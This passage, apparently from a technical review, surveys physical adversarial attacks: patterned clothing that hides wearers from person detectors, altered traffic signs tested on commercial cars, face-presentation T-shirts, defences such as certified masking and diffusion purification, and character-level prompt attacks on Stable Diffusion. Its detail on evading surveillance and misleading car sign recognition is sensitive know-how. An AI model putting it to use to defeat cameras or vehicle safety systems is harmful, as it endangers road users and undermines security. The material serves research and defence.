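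Every cell that a real object overlaps then contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses the objects. Liu and colleagues had stated the same objective for their untargeted attack, but in training they still drew the box around the patch.

A patch in the corner of a picture can affect the detection of a bicycle on the other side because a detector's prediction for one cell depends on much more than the pixels in that cell. Each layer of the network combines neighbouring values, so after many layers a single score may depend on a large part of the picture. This context normally helps detection, since a road, for example, makes a car more likely.

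Lee and Kolter plotted the confidence of the candidate boxes for a sample picture, before non-maximum suppression, and found that the patch attracted most of the boxes, so the attack had changed the predictions themselves. When they printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam, it had less effect on objects farther away and failed to suppress the most confident detections. They showed this on video but did not measure a success rate.

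Patches may affect transformers more directly, because attention layers let any part of the picture influence any other. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) cites research by Lovisotto and colleagues in which a patch that exploited attention greatly reduced the performance of DETR, an early transformer-based detector. Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test whether the patch transferred to other models or worked on later versions of DETR.

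### Modelling cloth

A board stays flat, but a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these changes by printing a chessboard on a shirt, filming people as they moved in it, and tracking the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then used a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, to estimate how far every other point p = (u, v) on the shirt had moved:

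Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p − qᵢ‖), where U(r) = r² log r

The points qᵢ are the tracked corners. The terms with coefficients *a* shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bending. The researchers fitted *a* and *c* to the observed movements, separately for horizontal and vertical displacement. They extended expectation over transformations to cloth by bending the pattern in these ways during optimisation, as well as varying its size, angle and brightness. They also printed 960 colour samples on a shirt to learn how printing changed each colour.

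The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer. The digital tests added the pattern to existing videos, and the other tests used printed shirts.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, no cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
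| Xu and colleagues' method, with cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The cloth model made a large difference on both detectors. The shirt worked well at angles of up to 20 degrees and distances of up to 4 metres, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. The pattern hid people running in place in 63 percent of frames but people sitting down in only 32 percent, because sitting covered more of the shirt.

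Wu and colleagues also simulated crumpled fabric with thin plate splines, but this made their patterns less effective. They attributed this to a harder optimisation problem, and the pattern did perform worse than their others in digital tests. Their results may differ from those of Xu and colleagues because Xu's group used deformations measured on a real shirt, while Wu's generated random ones. The two groups also used different training images and losses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cloth model.

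Without the cloth model, Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 pattern, worn on a sweatshirt, hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. They tested it in ten locations, photographing the wearer from the front and back at two distances. They counted a complete success only when the detector drew no box around the person.

Wu and colleagues found that a poster of the YOLOv2 pattern was much less effective when held upside down, so the attack didn't work merely by covering the body with bright colours. They also laid small paper patches on printed photographs and photographed the result. The patches on these "paper dolls" were printed very accurately and didn't move like cloth, yet they worked only slightly better than full-size posters. The researchers concluded that the camera's processing, pixelation and compression caused most of the loss of effectiveness between digital and physical tests.

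### Patterns that work from every side

A patch on the chest is of little use when its wearer turns away. Repeating the patch all over the garment does not fully solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies instead of one whole patch. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, tested this digitally with Thys and colleagues' patch. YOLOv2's average precision was 35.2 percent with the whole patch and 82.7 percent with pieces cut at random from the repeated patch.

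They solved this with a texture in which every piece works. They first trained a small network to generate patches from random numbers, using a design that treats every position in the image alike. They then searched for the best block of input numbers, treating its left edge as joined to its right and its top to its bottom. At each step, they cut a window from a random position on this wrapped block, generated the corresponding patch and tested it on the detector. The finished block can repeat across any length of cloth without a seam. Random pieces of the texture reduced average precision to 36.2 percent, almost as low as the whole patch had.

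For the physical tests, three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away. The researchers averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single threshold. Against YOLOv2, the average success rate was 89.3 percent for a dress, 77.1 percent for a T-shirt and 28.7 percent for a skirt, compared with 9.2 percent for clothing with random colours. Larger garments show the camera more of the texture. The T-shirt was almost completely effective from the front and back but weaker from the side, where less of the texture was visible. Its success rate also fell with distance, from 79.1 percent at 1.6 metres to 25.7 percent at 7 metres.

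### Transfer between detectors

Hu and colleagues also computed T-shirts on four detectors and tested each of them on six. The table gives average success rates over indoor and outdoor frames:

| Shirt computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8% | 70.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 45.3% | 0.9% |
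| Faster R-CNN | 61.7% | 23.7% | 93.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 69.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7% | 35.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 57.5% |

The YOLOv2 shirt worked in almost three quarters of cases against YOLOv2 and never against Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN shirt transferred much better. The YOLOv3 results are less certain because the researchers halved the size of the video frames for that detector. Their pattern mainly affected boxes of a certain size, and the people in the original frames were too large.

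In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, by contrast, a YOLOv2 patch transferred well to Faster R-CNN. It reduced one version's average precision for people from 82.2 to 21.5 percent, while a plain grey patch of the same size reduced it to 50.0 percent. But their YOLOv2 sweatshirts transferred poorly too, so the patterns seem to lose this transferability when printed and worn. Average precision can also make a garment look more effective than it is. Wu and colleagues noticed that detectors often drew several partial boxes around someone in a patterned shirt, which lowers average precision even though the system has detected the person.

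Optimising a pattern on several detectors at once partly solves the problem of poor transfer between them. Xu and colleagues' patterns for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN alone fooled the other detector in only 10 to 13 percent of digital frames. The team then optimised one pattern on both, giving more weight at each step to whichever detector it was fooling less. This pattern fooled YOLOv2 in 53 percent of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47 percent. Patterns made for a single detector worked better on that detector, but an attacker who doesn't know which of the two a camera uses would do better with the combined pattern.

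### Full-body clothing in 2025

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, covered the whole body with a patterned shirt and trousers. To account for viewing angle, they placed the pattern on a 3D model of a person and rendered it from many directions against photographs of real scenes. They also shifted the pattern by random amounts during optimisation, because a tailor can't align printed cloth perfectly and bodies differ in shape.

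Two people wore the clothes and turned around in front of a camera. Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.1 percent of frames. The clothes again worked least well from the side. When the wearers walked towards and away from the camera, clothes with a pattern computed against several versions of the detector at once evaded detection 99.2 percent of the time on average, and distance made little difference.

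This is a smaller advance than a comparison with the 57 percent of 2019 suggests. That figure was for YOLOv2, and Hu and colleagues' T-shirt had already reached 93.0 percent against Faster R-CNN in 2022, although under a different definition of success. The detectors are also old. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015. Zhang and colleagues also attacked FCOS, which dates from 2019, but only with a digital version of the pattern. Xu, Wu, Hu, Zhang and their colleagues all measured success on convolutional detectors, so their results are weak evidence of how well the clothes would work against a transformer. The patch attack on DETR is a reason not to assume that transformers are immune.

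### Tracking and infrared cameras

These success rates are all measured on individual frames, but surveillance systems often track people over time. A tracker links detections from successive frames into a path for each person and can usually bridge short gaps. If an attack succeeds in 57 percent of frames, the detector still finds the wearer in the other 43 percent, which may be enough to maintain the path. Even at 96.1 percent, ten seconds of video at 25 frames per second would contain about ten detections. Whether the tracker can maintain a path from those depends on when they occur and how it handles gaps.

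The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure how long an attack's effect lasts, as well as how often the detector misses someone. Tracking gives attackers another goal. A pattern might make the system confuse two people's paths or maintain a path for someone who isn't there. The wearer would remain visible, but the record of where they went would be wrong. The survey cites PapMOT, a printable patch from 2024 that interferes with how a tracker links detections to identities.

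Thermal infrared cameras record heat, so a pattern that relies on printed colours may have little effect on them. Researchers have instead attached small heated bulbs, blocks and other thermal materials to people or their clothes. Many night-time systems combine visible and thermal images. An attack on these has to work in both, because a garment that hides its wearer from an ordinary camera could still leave a clear human shape in the thermal image.

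Dela Cruz and colleagues describe patches from 2023 and 2025 that target both kinds of image, and clothing from 2026 that the wearer can activate with heat. Such clothing could look harmless during an inspection and take effect later. Their survey compares these attacks but doesn't give success rates. They note that far fewer papers test tracking or combined sensors than single frames from one camera.

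## How the patterns fare against deployed systems and defences

Most published success rates for adversarial patterns come from models that researchers could download and test one frame at a time. A commercial product usually runs an unknown model, may combine detections over time, and may include a defence. Traffic-sign recognition in cars is convenient for measuring the difference, because the car displays the signs it recognises, so researchers can see whether an attack worked.

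### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried to make a production car read the wrong speed limit without access to its software. They trained their own classifiers on German speed signs, used them to compute altered signs, and limited the changes to shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage.

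Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the researchers first screened their candidates on a television. They photographed about 1,500 altered signs on the screen from various angles and distances, then ran the photographs through a classifier they hadn't used to generate the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90 percent of the views from which it could recognise the original sign. They chose a final set from these by hand, printed it, and drove the car past the signs on a test track at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour.

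About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and the ones that worked did so on almost every lap. The researchers also counted a sign as successful if it froze the recognition system for about a minute, but not if the car ignored it. The 40 percent figure comes from one unnamed car and from signs that had passed heavy screening, so it is a poor guide to how often an arbitrary pattern would work. This may not matter to an attacker, who needs only one reliable sign.

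In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four car models, all from 2023 or 2024. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they used, to protect the manufacturers. The car they call C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits.

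The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. One was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' road-sign stickers, adapted to object detectors. The others came from Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun, at 5 miles per hour. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

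| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | C2, stop sign | All other cars and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 3 of 3 runs with Faster R-CNN, 0 of 3 with YOLOv5 | 0 of 24 runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 3 of 3 runs with YOLOv5, 0 of 3 with Faster R-CNN | 0 of 24 runs |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. Under the other two, C2 did not show the stop sign on any run. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. How well an attack transferred between academic models was a poor guide to its success on cars. The attack with the lowest reported transfer rate caused one of the two failures. The attack with the highest rate caused none, although Jia and colleagues had reported fooling an unidentified commercial car with it.

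The low rate probably isn't due to poor copies of the attacks, because the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used to compute them. The small number of runs is a bigger concern. An attack that works 60 percent of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6 percent of tests, so some of the 28 combinations might work occasionally. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The true share is probably smaller, because that figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

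The two studies are compatible because they selected their patterns differently. Morgulis and colleagues started with 1,500 candidates and printed only the most promising, while Wang and colleagues tested 12 altered signs without screening them first. Most transferred patterns seem to fail on most cars, but an attacker who can screen many candidates may find one that reliably fools a particular car.

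### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and found that some cars store a sign once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

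This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because a single detection is enough to defeat the attack. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a stop sign as it approaches, and a pattern has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign each time. If the chances are independent, the pattern has to work all ten times:

P(sign stays hidden) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

Memory has the opposite effect on an appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that isn't there. Such an attack needs to work only once. If it has a 10 percent chance each time, then

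P(false sign appears) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

The weak appearing attack therefore beats the strong hiding attack. More generally, if an attack succeeds with probability fⱼ at moment j, the two probabilities are

hiding: Πⱼ fⱼ  appearing: 1 − Πⱼ (1 − fⱼ)

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks. They printed altered stop signs, photographed them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and tested them on the same models used to compute the alterations. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and over different assumptions about how long a car needs to store a sign.

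| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' pattern hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car that remembers earlier detections would almost certainly detect the sign as it approached. Zhao and colleagues designed both hiding and appearing attacks. When Wang and colleagues transferred these attacks to six other models and accounted for memory, the appearing attack succeeded 64.2 percent of the time and the hiding attack 12.4 percent.

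The tests on the four cars didn't include appearing attacks, so the greater danger from false signs is a prediction. The formulas also treat the moments as independent, although successive frames look similar and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. This dependence makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed, and appearing attacks less likely, than the formulas predict. In the extreme case, where an attack works at every moment or at none, the probabilities in the example go back to 90 and 10 percent.

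Memory also doesn't explain which cars resisted. C1 had no memory for signs and no attack fooled it, while C2 had one and was the only car that failed. Differences between the cars' recognition models must therefore matter too, but only the manufacturers can inspect those models.

The slow test speed may also have made the cars look safer than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. If a car stores a sign after detecting it for one second, a pattern with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each second would keep it hidden throughout about 10 percent of slow approaches and 66 percent of fast ones.

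### Testing patches in reconstructed scenes

A hiding attack can fail because of one bad viewpoint, so it is useful to know which viewpoints a patch works from. Photographing a printed patch from thousands of positions takes too long, and pasting a digital patch onto existing pictures ignores much of what happens to a real object. *AdvScene* describes a method between these two. Software uses many photographs to reconstruct a real place as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The researchers compute a patch from one view, attach it to an object in the reconstruction, and render the scene from other positions.

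To check the method, the researchers stuck printed patches on seven real objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed each object from many positions. They then rendered the reconstructed scenes from the same positions. The patches made a classifier give the chosen wrong label in 45.26 percent of the real photographs and 45.96 percent of the rendered images. Patches pasted onto pictures of the scene succeeded 51.72 percent of the time. The researchers measured agreement with the real photographs by subtracting the difference in success rates from 100, which gave 99.30 percent for the reconstructions and 93.54 percent for the pasted patches.

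This measure compares average success rates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The results for particular views are more informative:

| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 metre, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Over 3 metres, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 metres, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

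At close range and a steep angle, the real patches almost never worked, while the pasted ones appeared to work more than half the time. But beyond 3 metres, the reconstructions greatly overstated the patches' success, and pasting was more accurate. The researchers suggest that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object fills fewer pixels.

They then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, 28 of which came from recordings of real driving. Attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label often failed abruptly as the camera moved away from the original view. Attacks that only had to remove the right label, or hide an object from a detector, weakened more gradually. In the driving scenes, moving the camera in one direction could weaken the attack much more than moving it in the other, because a car's camera views a roadside sign from one side.

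Expectation over transformations did more than any other technique to widen the range of views in which a patch worked. Without it, patches had almost no effect away from the original view. Most of its benefit came from simulating changes of position and angle, while simulating only blur or camera noise hardly helped. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at steep angles.

These tests help explain why a patch that works well in a demonstration may not hide a sign from a passing car. But the driving results are less certain than the others, because cars usually detect signs from more than 3 metres away, where the reconstructions were least accurate.

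### Certified masking

A car's memory of a sign protects against attacks only by accident, since its designers presumably wanted the display to stay correct until the car had passed the sign. Other methods are designed to stop attacks. Testing them on existing patterns isn't enough, because an attacker who knows about a defence can mount an adaptive attack, which includes the defence in the optimisation to compute a pattern that defeats both it and the model. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every such attack within stated limits.

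*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence for image classifiers that works by covering parts of the picture. The defender doesn't know where a patch might be, but assumes a maximum size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one will cover a patch of that size wherever it is. For a patch 32 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide, are enough.

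The defence then works as follows:

1. It covers the picture with each mask in turn and classifies all 36 versions. If they all get the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each version with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting versions get that same minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

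The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it does, and someone then adds a patch. One of the first masks covers the patch, so that version gets the correct label and the 36 versions can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second step, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the version whose first mask covers the patch has a correct minority label. All its second-round versions get the same label, so the defence returns the correct answer.

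Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this requirement. The table gives results on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture. It includes PatchGuard, the earlier defence that masks abnormally strong internal features.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | none | – |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672.4 ms |
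| PatchCleanser, adjusted for speed | 82.7% | 44.3% | 78.8 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44.2 ms |

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, and no patch within the limits can push accuracy on these test pictures below 62.1 percent, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But it takes 672 milliseconds to process each picture, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 9 metres. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, or running the masked versions in parallel on several processors.

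The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but it covers only patches within set limits on size, shape and number, and an attacker can exceed those limits. Certified accuracy falls to 46.1 percent when the defence has to allow for a patch covering 8 percent of the picture, and to 20.5 percent for one covering a quarter. In a test on 500 pictures, allowing for any rectangle that covered 1 percent of the picture, instead of only a square, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2 to 49.8 percent. Allowing for two patches of 1 percent each reduced it to 45.8 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for a single patch of 2 percent.

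Many patterns that work in the physical world are larger than this. The patches in *AdvScene* normally covered 20 percent of the target object, and patterned clothes can cover most of a person. The proof also applies only to classifiers and doesn't carry over directly to object detectors.

### Finding and removing patches

Applying dozens of masks is slow, so other defences try to locate the patch and remove only that. PatchGuard does this inside the network. It is much faster than PatchCleanser with 36 masks, but the networks it depends on classify ordinary pictures much less accurately.

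Minority Reports, an earlier defence that also moves a mask over the picture, raises an alarm without trying to recover the right label. Its certified figure against the same 2 percent patch reached 74.3 percent when Xiang and colleagues accepted a loss of ordinary accuracy. When they adjusted it to keep ordinary accuracy near 84 percent, the figure was about 60 percent, roughly the same as PatchCleanser's. But PatchCleanser returns the correct label for those pictures, while an attacker can make Minority Reports raise an alarm every time. An alarm may be useful at a staffed border gate, but it is much less useful in a driverless car, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can do so by triggering it.

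Defences that look for a patch but come with no proof that they work are easier to evade for an attacker who knows how they work. Against Jujutsu, which relies on saliency maps, the attacker only has to add a term to the attack's objective that penalises the patch for standing out on the map. Defences that cut out the patch can remove a small square and leave the person visible, but cutting out a patterned shirt and trousers would remove most of the person. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single set of patterned clothes defeated several defences.

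### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models can clean a picture without locating the perturbation. A method called DiffPure adds random noise to the picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This process is meant to drown out the perturbation and then restore a natural-looking picture.

The protection reported for DiffPure has shrunk as the tests have improved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reviews the results on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's designers reported 70.64 percent accuracy under attack, but two later teams put it at 46.84 and 45.83 percent. One of these teams recommended an attack that calculates gradients through the whole purification process and averages them over many random draws of noise. When a third team fixed the noise, so that the attacker knew which draw the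 defence would use, accuracy fell to 16.8 percent.

The last figure is too pessimistic for most real uses, because a defender can draw fresh noise for every picture, but it shows how much of the protection comes from randomness. Liu and Wei found that the random noise affected the purified picture about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. A gradient calculated for one draw is therefore a poor guide to the next, so the attacker struggles to find a good perturbation even when one exists. They also found that averaging over many draws doesn't fully solve this problem. The figures of about 46 percent may overstate the protection, since someone could find a better way to search for perturbations.

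Purification also moves an attacked picture further from the original, not closer as its designers had suggested. Liu and Wei found that the distance more than tripled, from 1.08 to 3.64. The part of the protection that doesn't depend on randomness seems to come from compression. With the noise fixed, purification shrank the radius of a group of slightly different versions of a picture from about 1.00 to 0.24. Only a small part of the difference that the attacker introduced then reaches the classifier.

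Purification takes a lot of computation because the diffusion model usually has to run many times for each picture. It can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking, since it changes unaltered pictures too. Adversarial training avoids the extra computation at the time of use. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 kept 45.8 percent accuracy on the same benchmark, but the networks and attacks differed, so the comparison is only rough.

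The purification figures are for faint changes spread over the whole picture. Added noise may drown out these changes, including the cloaks that artists add to their work, but a bold printed patch would probably survive unless the defender added enough noise to damage the rest of the picture.

### Presentation checks for faces

Face recognition systems also need protection from simple tricks, such as holding up a photograph of someone else. The standard term is a presentation attack, which covers anything a person presents to the camera to interfere with the system. Many systems include a liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person, or a more general check for printed paper, screens and masks.

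Some of these tricks work very well on an unprotected system. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which photographs and replayed videos fooled systems more than 90 percent of the time. A stricter matching threshold can help against cruder copies. In a test of custom silicone masks on two commercial systems, up to 28.2 percent passed when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons between strangers, and none passed when it allowed one in 10,000.

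Ibsen and colleagues studied T-shirts printed with an ordinary picture of a face, using 1,608 recordings of people wearing 100 different shirts. The attack requires no computed pattern, and the wearer can hide the shirt under a jacket until the last moment. Three face detectors found the printed face more than 99 percent of the time, but they usually also found the wearer's real face. When the wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face only 7.6 percent of the time. In an earlier test with the same shirts, two recognition systems accepted about 99 percent of the attacks when the real face was hidden and the attacker knew which photograph was on file.

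Existing checks did poorly on the shirts. The best of five had an equal error rate of about 12.5 percent, meaning that with its threshold set so that the two error rates matched, it let through about one attack in eight and rejected about one genuine user in eight.

These checks had examined only the cropped face. The researchers instead used the whole picture and compared the position of the face with that of the body. One detector draws a box around the person and another draws a box around each face. A genuine user's face has its top close to the top of the body, while a face on a T-shirt is much lower. This comparison separated all the attacks from all 152 recordings of genuine users. It requires a person detector in addition to the system's existing face detector.

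The perfect score may not hold outside the laboratory. The researchers chose the best threshold using the same recordings they used to calculate the score, and they filmed them all with one type of camera in front of a plain white wall. The method also assumes only one person is in view.

An attacker who knew about the check could hold the printed face in front of their own. Ibsen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with the older checks on the cropped face. Someone could also wear a pattern that hides them from the person detector. The comparison then returns no score because it has no body to use, so the system would have to refuse entry to anyone without a score.

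Position checks and basic liveness checks do little against computed makeup or eyeglass frames, because the wearer is a live person with one face in the expected place. To stop these attacks, the system has to detect the pattern itself or use a recognition model that the pattern doesn't fool.

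## Attacking an image generator through its prompt

An attacker who can change only the words of a prompt can't take the small steps along a gradient that work on images. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (49,408 tokens in CLIP). The text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, and almost no point between two such lists corresponds to anything an attacker could type.

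Anyone who reads the prompt can also see the change, such as five stray characters at the end, whereas few people would notice a pixel that is two steps too bright. Researchers therefore limit how many characters or words an attack may change.

It is less clear who the attacker would be, since most people write their own prompts. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) suggests it could be an autocomplete plug-in that adds words the user doesn't check. The paper also recommends using such attacks to find a model's weaknesses before release, which requires no attacker.

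### Searching without small steps

A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, which allows about 7.7 billion possible five-character additions to a prompt. Trying them all would take too long, so researchers mostly use three kinds of search.

Relaxed gradient search temporarily treats the choice of token as continuous. In place of one token v with embedding eᵥ, it uses a weighted mixture of many:

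e = Σᵥ pᵥ eᵥ, with every pᵥ ≥ 0 and Σᵥ pᵥ = 1

The weights pᵥ are continuous, so projected gradient descent can optimize them. At the end, the search keeps only the token with the largest weight. That token may work much worse than the mixture, just as a perturbation can lose its effect when printed.

Greedy search tries every character in the first position, keeps the best, and moves on to the next position. Five positions take only 475 trials, but the search can miss characters that work only in combination.

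Genetic search starts with a set of random strings, scores them, keeps the best, and randomly alters those to make new ones. After many rounds, it may find combinations that greedy search misses.

### Five characters against Stable Diffusion

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, tried all three on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022 whose CLIP text encoder τ anyone can download. The attack looks for an altered prompt x′ whose embedding points as far away as possible from that of the original prompt x:

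minimise over x′: cos( τ(x), τ(x′) )

This is the same objective as in dodging face recognition, with a sentence in place of a face. The attacker may add one "word" of up to five characters. Zhuang and colleagues used a genetic search with 50 rounds of 20 candidates, and each candidate required only one pass through the text encoder. The search never runs the generator, whereas an earlier attack they cite needed 10,000 generator queries for each prompt.

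They tested the attack on 20 simple scenes written by ChatGPT and generated 10 images for each. To measure the effect, they used the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. A lower score means a poorer match:

| Goal | No attack | Random characters | Greedy | Relaxed gradient | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the whole picture | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
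| Erase one object | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

For the first goal, the text is the original prompt. Random characters lowered the score by 0.006, and the genetic search lowered it by 0.074, about 12 times as much. Classifiers show a similar gap between random and computed changes.

One of the prompts was "A black bicycle against a brick wall". The genetic search added a capital E followed by a digit and some punctuation, which lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, and the generator produced robots. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined to suggest the film *WALL-E*, so they tried more direct versions, generating ten images for each from the same starting noise. Adding "E" gave 0.297 and adding "WALLE" gave 0.291. Changing "wall" to "wall-E" gave 0.285 and occasionally produced a robot. The film may still contribute, but a plain reference to it doesn't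 explain the effect of the string the search found.

### Erasing one object

To remove the bicycle and leave the wall, the attacker has to know which parts of the embedding carry the bicycle. Zhuang and colleagues estimated this by comparison. For a prompt that mentioned a young man, they had ChatGPT write ten sentences about unrelated scenes that all ended in "and a young man". They then deleted those words from each sentence and subtracted the new embedding from the old:

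dᵢ = τ(sᵢ) − τ(sᵢ′)

Here sᵢ is a sentence with the young man and sᵢ′ is the same sentence without him. A dimension j of the embedding counts as a key dimension if its value moved in a consistent direction across the n sentences:

| Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ) | > 0.9n

With ten sentences, all ten differences must have the same sign. If the signs were random and independent, only about 1 dimension in 512 would pass. The attack then minimises the cosine similarity over the key dimensions only.

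In the published examples, the bicycle disappears and the brick wall stays. To measure removal, Zhuang and colleagues scored each image against the words "This is a photo of" followed by the object's name, and the average fell from 0.229 to 0.186. They give no score for pictures that never contained the object, so it isn't clear how close 0.186 is to complete removal. The scores also don't measure whether the rest of the scene stayed intact, so the example images are the only evidence for that.

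### A larger test with longer prompts

Twenty prompts is a small sample, and a later test on the same generator found weaker effects. In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated 50,000 images for each attack. Their short prompts were "A photo of" followed by one of 1,000 ImageNet class names, and their long prompts were detailed descriptions written by ChatGPT. They also tested their own stronger search, which alters three characters inside the prompt and adds three at the end. "Text similarity" in the table is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, which the attacks minimise.

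| Attack | Short prompts: text similarity | Short prompts: CLIP score | Long prompts: text similarity | Long prompts: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| Xia and colleagues, added characters only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.799 | 0.323 |
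| Xia and colleagues, altered characters only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
| Xia and colleagues, both | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

When Xia and colleagues tested Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search, it lowered the score by 0.022 on short prompts, less than a third of the drop Zhuang and colleagues had reported, and had no effect on long ones. The two tests used different prompts, and Xia and colleagues had a reason to favor their own method, but their larger sample suggests that the 2023 result depended on the 20 scenes used. The attack probably fails on long prompts because they mention the same subject in several ways, so a few added characters leave most of the description intact.

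Xia and colleagues' combined attack had a much larger effect, nearly all of which came from the altered characters. This is less surprising given that "goldfish" is the only informative word in "A photo of a goldfish". Changing three of its letters may leave the generator with no usable information about the subject, and a person might not recognise the word either.

### Making a chosen object appear

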